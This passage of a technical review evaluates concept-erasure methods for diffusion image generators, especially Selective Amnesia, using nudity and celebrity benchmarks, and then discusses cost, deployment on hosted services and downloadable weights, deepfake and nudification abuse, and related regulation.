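Xiang and colleagues set the combined rule's thresholds on 83 labelled images, giving priority to avoiding false alarms. The rule raised none on those images but missed 4 of the 19 that contained nudity. Images may therefore contain nudity even when the rule detects none, and the rule could be less accurate on new images than on those used to set it.

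Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model to score each image's safety from 1 to 5. Another method, RECE, performed about as well as theirs under NudeNet but worse on this score. Their instructions to the model also covered gore, hate speech and illegal activity, so the score doesn't measure nudity alone.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses NudeNet at a threshold of 0.8 to reduce false alarms. It recommends reading the two kinds of result together, because a low rate of flagged images doesn't establish that the pictures still fit their prompts. Heng and Soh had noticed that problem by eye in ESD's output.

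### I2P results in 2026

Newer methods remove nearly all the nudity that NudeNet detects in SD v1.4's I2P images. *TEA* reports 8 remaining detections at a threshold of 0.6, a reduction of more than 99%. Its baseline must therefore have been above 800, close to Heng and Soh's 809, so this is one of the fairer comparisons with SA's 292 detections.

TEA retrains only the text encoder, which takes about five seconds. It uses 250 pairs of prompts, such as one for a topless woman in a garden and another for a woman in a summer dress in a garden, and makes the encoder's outputs for each pair hard to tell apart. As in SA, the user supplies an acceptable alternative, but in TEA each alternative keeps the rest of the scene.

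*SAEmnesia* reports 9 detections for a method that adjusts two of the model's internal features while it runs, and 47 when it adjusts only one. Lee and colleagues reduced the share of flagged I2P images from 17.8% to 0.66%, and several older methods in their comparison also fell below 1%. The best methods now leave so little to remove on SD v1.4 that I2P is no longer a good way to compare them.

Lee and colleagues' retrained text encoder produced a much smaller proportional reduction in flagged images on FLUX than on SD v1.4. The unmodified FLUX model produced flagged images for only 4.49% of the I2P prompts, and swapping in the retrained encoder lowered this to 3.23%. The lowest figure for any single method they tested on FLUX was 1.83%.

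*ScaleErasure* (2026) applies erasure to a generator that builds an image from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. Its method cut nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 1,042 to 182, and 98 of the remaining detections were armpits. On the same generator, SLD Medium left 744 detections and ESD-u left 296, reductions of 29% and 72%. Both were less effective there than in Heng and Soh's test on SD v1.4, so a method's result on one generator does not reliably predict its result on another.

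## How later tests rated the erasures, and what they can do against misuse

Heng and Soh never measured how SA affected ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion. Moon, Lee and colleagues at POSTECH, a South Korean university, measured this in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), for which they reran SA and six other erasure methods on SD v1.5.

### How the benchmark works

Moon and colleagues chose 33 targets: ten celebrities (including Pitt and Jolie), ten artists' styles, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). For each target, a language model listed 15 attributes, such as clothing and surroundings, and then wrote about 10,000 prompts that each combined up to three of them. Heng and Soh had used 50 prompts per celebrity. One of the new prompts places Ariana Grande on a velvet couch in a recording studio. The sample prompts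 all contain the celebrity's name, so this test, too, provides little evidence about prompts that only describe a person.

Moon and colleagues used the GIPHY detector to check for celebrities and Q16 to check for unsafe content. Q16 is a classifier that flags inappropriate images in general and doesn't count body parts. To measure ordinary image quality, they generated pictures from 30,000 captions in a standard photo collection and used FID to compare them with real photographs.

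They also tested whether each method erased too much. For every target, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP, the network that interprets prompts for Stable Diffusion. They made ten pictures for each word and recorded how often the pictures showed what the word named.

Besides SA, SLD, ESD and MACE, the comparison includes three methods this report has not yet discussed. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) recalculates the cross-attention weights without training. Ablating Concept (AC) trains the model to respond to the target's name as it would to a replacement prompt. RECELER adds a small trained module that suppresses the target.

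| Method | Celebrities: images showing the target | Celebrities: FID | Celebrities: success on related words | Unsafe content: images flagged | Unsafe content: FID | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SD v1.5 | 62.8% | 13.2 | 0.698 | 64.7% | 13.2 | – |
| SLD | 1.2% | 15.7 | 0.563 | 33.9% | 17.8 | 3.7 |
| AC | 2.2% | 13.9 | 0.676 | 43.8% | 16.4 | 3.7 |
| ESD | 8.5% | 14.0 | 0.384 | 34.3% | 15.7 | 4.0 |
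| UCE | 0.1% | 13.7 | 0.696 | 60.3% | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| SA | 0.2% | 23.7 | 0.127 | 32.7% | 53.4 | 5.7 |
| RECELER | 0.8% | 13.9 | 0.337 | 27.2% | 15.9 | 3.3 |
| MACE | 0.2% | 13.0 | 0.469 | 34.4% | 22.2 | 4.9 |

The average rank covers nine measures, including some that the table leaves out, such as computing time. SA came last of the seven.

### Celebrities disappeared, along with much else

In Moon and colleagues' test, SA removed the celebrities almost completely. The detector found Pitt in 59.0% of the original model's images and Jolie in 58.9%, and in 0.0% for both after SA. ESD left the target in far more images than SA did, although ESD-x had removed more of the likeness than SA in Heng and Soh's 2023 test. Heng and Soh averaged probabilities over faces, while Moon and colleagues counted images.

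The erasure also held for prompts translated into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, where the share of images showing the celebrity fell from 68.6% to 0.1%. AC did worse on these prompts than on English ones, leaving the celebrity in 12.8% of images.

But SA badly damaged the rest of the model. FID against real photographs rose from 13.2 to 23.7, while no other method exceeded 15.7 for celebrities. Erasing Pitt did the least damage, with an FID of 19.1, compared with 23.8 for Jolie. Moon and colleagues also used FID to compare each model's pictures after erasure with the original model's. SA scored 19.6, and the other methods scored 4.2 or less.

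The losses were even clearer for related words. After SA erased Taylor Swift, the model's success rate fell from eight pictures in ten to one in ten for Hillary Clinton, and from ten in ten to none for "rapper". Heng and Soh's few samples of other celebrities evidently made SA seem to leave more intact than it does.

(Moon and colleagues' summary puts SA's fall on this measure at 0.482 to 0.099 for celebrities. Their person-by-person results average 0.698 and 0.127, and list the lower pair under artists' styles, so the summary probably swapped the two categories. Success fell by about four-fifths either way.)

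SA did better at keeping the rest of a scene when the prompt named the erased celebrity. Its pictures included about 48% of the other requested objects, compared with 56% for the original model. This partly supports Heng and Soh's observation that SA's pictures stay related to the prompt. However, ESD's pictures included 54%, so the test did not reproduce SA's advantage over ESD.

AC is the most useful comparison with SA because Moon and colleagues gave both methods the same replacements, "middle aged man" and "middle aged woman". AC left the target in 2.2% of images, but its FID was 13.9 and it still drew nearly all the related words that the original model could draw. A developer who wants to choose the substitute can therefore use AC and do much less damage to the model than with SA. A developer who doesn't need that choice could use UCE, which removed slightly more of the likeness than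 SA and did almost no harm on these measures.

### Nudity and other unsafe content

For the three kinds of unsafe content together, SA cut the share of flagged images from 64.7% to 32.7%, and only RECELER did better. SA did less well on nudity alone, where the share fell from 51.5% to 29.8%. Four methods reduced it further, RECELER to 16.3%, ESD to 22.2%, SLD to 22.5% and AC to 27.5%. SA had also trailed ESD and SLD in the 2023 counts on I2P.

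Moon and colleagues also ran the I2P prompts. The share of images flagged as inappropriate fell from 33.9% to 25.7% with SA, compared with 18.9% for ESD and 16.0% for SLD. These figures include every kind of content that Q16 flags, so they don't contradict the 64% fall in exposed body parts that Heng and Soh reported.

SA only partly reduced nudity, and it damaged other pictures so severely that few people would accept the trade-off. Its FID reached 53.4, more than twice that of the next-worst method. The original model drew a recognisable baby in all ten pictures and a machine in eight, but the SA version drew neither in any.

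### Whether the settings explain the damage

For celebrities, Moon and colleagues used Heng and Soh's surrogate and report leaving the other training settings unchanged. They used SD v1.5 instead of v1.4, but the other six methods also ran on v1.5 without comparable damage. The celebrity results are therefore a fair test of the published method.

The unsafe-content test departed further from the original. Heng and Soh had replaced nudity with "a person wearing clothes". Moon and colleagues trained one model to forget nudity, violence and disturbing images together, and replaced them all with "people". That word doesn't specify clothing, and it is an odd replacement for a scene such as a burning city. Moon and colleagues also don't state which layers they trained. For nudity, Heng and Soh had trained only the layers outside cross-attention, so a different choice could have changed both the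 erasure and the damage.

These differences make the 29.8% figure a poor guide to how well SA would remove nudity with its original settings. They seem less likely to explain all the damage, because AC had the same broad task and the same substitute, and its FID was only 16.4. SA also did serious damage in the celebrity test, where the settings matched.

A more likely cause is that Heng and Soh used only 5,000 replay images, a number they had already blamed for poorer image quality on STL10. They suggested using more, but neither they nor Moon and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion.

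*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* re-evaluated ten erasure methods in 2025 and found that most had difficulty preserving content they were not meant to erase. In Moon and colleagues' comparison, SA did unusually large damage to such content.

### What an erasure costs

Heng and Soh's celebrity training took about 80 GPU-hours, or 12 in their faster preliminary runs. Moon and colleagues measured 28,585 minutes (more than 476 hours) for Selective Amnesia on one GPU of the same type. They measured 106 minutes for ESD, an hour for AC and about six seconds for UCE.

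Part of the gap arises because Moon and colleagues included the time spent preparing data, whereas Heng and Soh reported the training time. Preparation is slow because of the Fisher penalty. Estimating it for a diffusion model means adding up the prediction error over all the noise levels for each image. With 5,000 images and 1,000 levels, a full calculation needs five million predictions.

This estimate depends on the original model and the general images, not on the person to be erased. A developer could therefore calculate it once and reuse it for each new name, as long as every erasure started from the same original model. The developer would still have to repeat the training each time.

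SA's computing demands have also limited independent testing. *UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods for erasing styles and objects but left out SA because it needed too much computing power and time, though it included a method that took 29,700 seconds, or just over eight hours.

### A hosted service that runs only the erased model

On a hosted service, users send prompts to a company's computers and never receive the model's weights. If the company runs only an erased model, someone who asks for one of the erased celebrities will usually get a different face. This is the most favourable setting for erasure because users have no access to the original model.

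SA has little advantage over SLD on a hosted service, because users there can't switch off SLD's steering. In Moon and colleagues' test, SLD left the celebrity in only 1.2% of images, did much less damage than SA and needed no training. A company can also block prompts or check finished pictures. Moon and colleagues note that users can get around such filters, so erasure may still be useful as an additional safeguard.

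A real service would have to handle repeated requests. Zhang and colleagues erased six styles one after another and measured how well each model kept everything else. UCE's average accuracy on the content it was supposed to keep dropped from 81.42% to 29.38% at the second request. So good results from a single erasure, like UCE's in Moon and colleagues' test, don't guarantee that a company could keep erasing more names.

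US law mainly applies after someone has made the image. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic computer-made ones. It gave platforms that host users' posts until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Erasure could prevent some of these images from being made, but only on services that adopt it and only for the content they erase.

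### Weights that anyone can download

Publishing an erased version of SD v1.4 does not withdraw the original, so a person who wants to make a deepfake can still use it. The erased version mainly helps people who don't want to produce such images by accident.

Erasure would be more useful if a developer applied it before releasing a new model, so that no unerased version was available. Even then, erased content can sometimes be recovered. The developer would also have to decide in advance whom to erase, and could not recall released copies if someone else later asked to be erased.

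In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants made to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. People had built the variants on Stable Diffusion and other models, and 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Releasing an official version of Stable Diffusion with concepts erased would do little for these people while the variants and the original models remain available.

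### Altered photographs of private people

Nudification tools start from a photograph of a clothed person and make that person appear naked. The likeness comes from the photograph, so the model doesn't need to have learned the person's name or face. Erasing "Brad Pitt" from a model therefore doesn't protect a schoolteacher whose picture someone has copied from social media.

Regulators have begun to respond to this kind of abuse. In December 2025 the UK government announced plans to ban creating and supplying nudification tools. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to undress others in photographs.

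Some researchers have begun to erase people from models that work from faces instead of names. In *PIU*, Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues studied Arc2Face, which generates new pictures of a person from a numerical description of their face. They point out that methods for erasing concepts from prompts do not directly apply, because Arc2Face always uses the same prompt and only the face description changes.

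Their remedy resembles SA's use of a surrogate. They retrain the model so that a description of the target's face produces another person, called the anchor. The anchor must be different enough from the target to remove the likeness, but similar enough for the model to keep producing realistic faces. They change only 4.29% of the model's parameters, and a separate part of the training preserves other people's faces.

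PIU still needs photographs of the person to be erased, so private people would have to know about the model, contact its developer and supply pictures before anyone misused it. In addition, Arc2Face creates new portraits rather than editing uploaded photographs, so success on Arc2Face would not show that PIU can stop a nudification tool.

Erasing nudity is a more promising approach to these tools than erasing identities, because a model that could not draw naked bodies could protect even people who are on no list. SA falls well short of that. It left 20% of the detected exposed body parts on Heng and Soh's direct prompt and 36% on I2P. Both tests used only text prompts, so they don't show how much nudity SA would remove when the user starts from a photograph. The makers of a tool designed to undress people would have no reason to install the erasure, so it could help only on general-purpose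 services whose operators want to prevent this use.

### The warning about erasing history

Heng and Soh warned that someone could use SA maliciously, for example to erase historical events. A developer who can make the model replace a celebrity with a stranger could also make it replace a massacre with a peaceful street scene. If the picture were believable, a user might not realise that the developer had chosen the substitute.

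A hosted service would make this harder to discover, because users could not compare its pictures with those of the original model. With downloadable weights, researchers could run both versions on the same prompts and compare the results. Heng and Soh urged the research community to use such tools carefully, to improve generative models and not to cause further harm, but they proposed no technical safeguard against such misuse.
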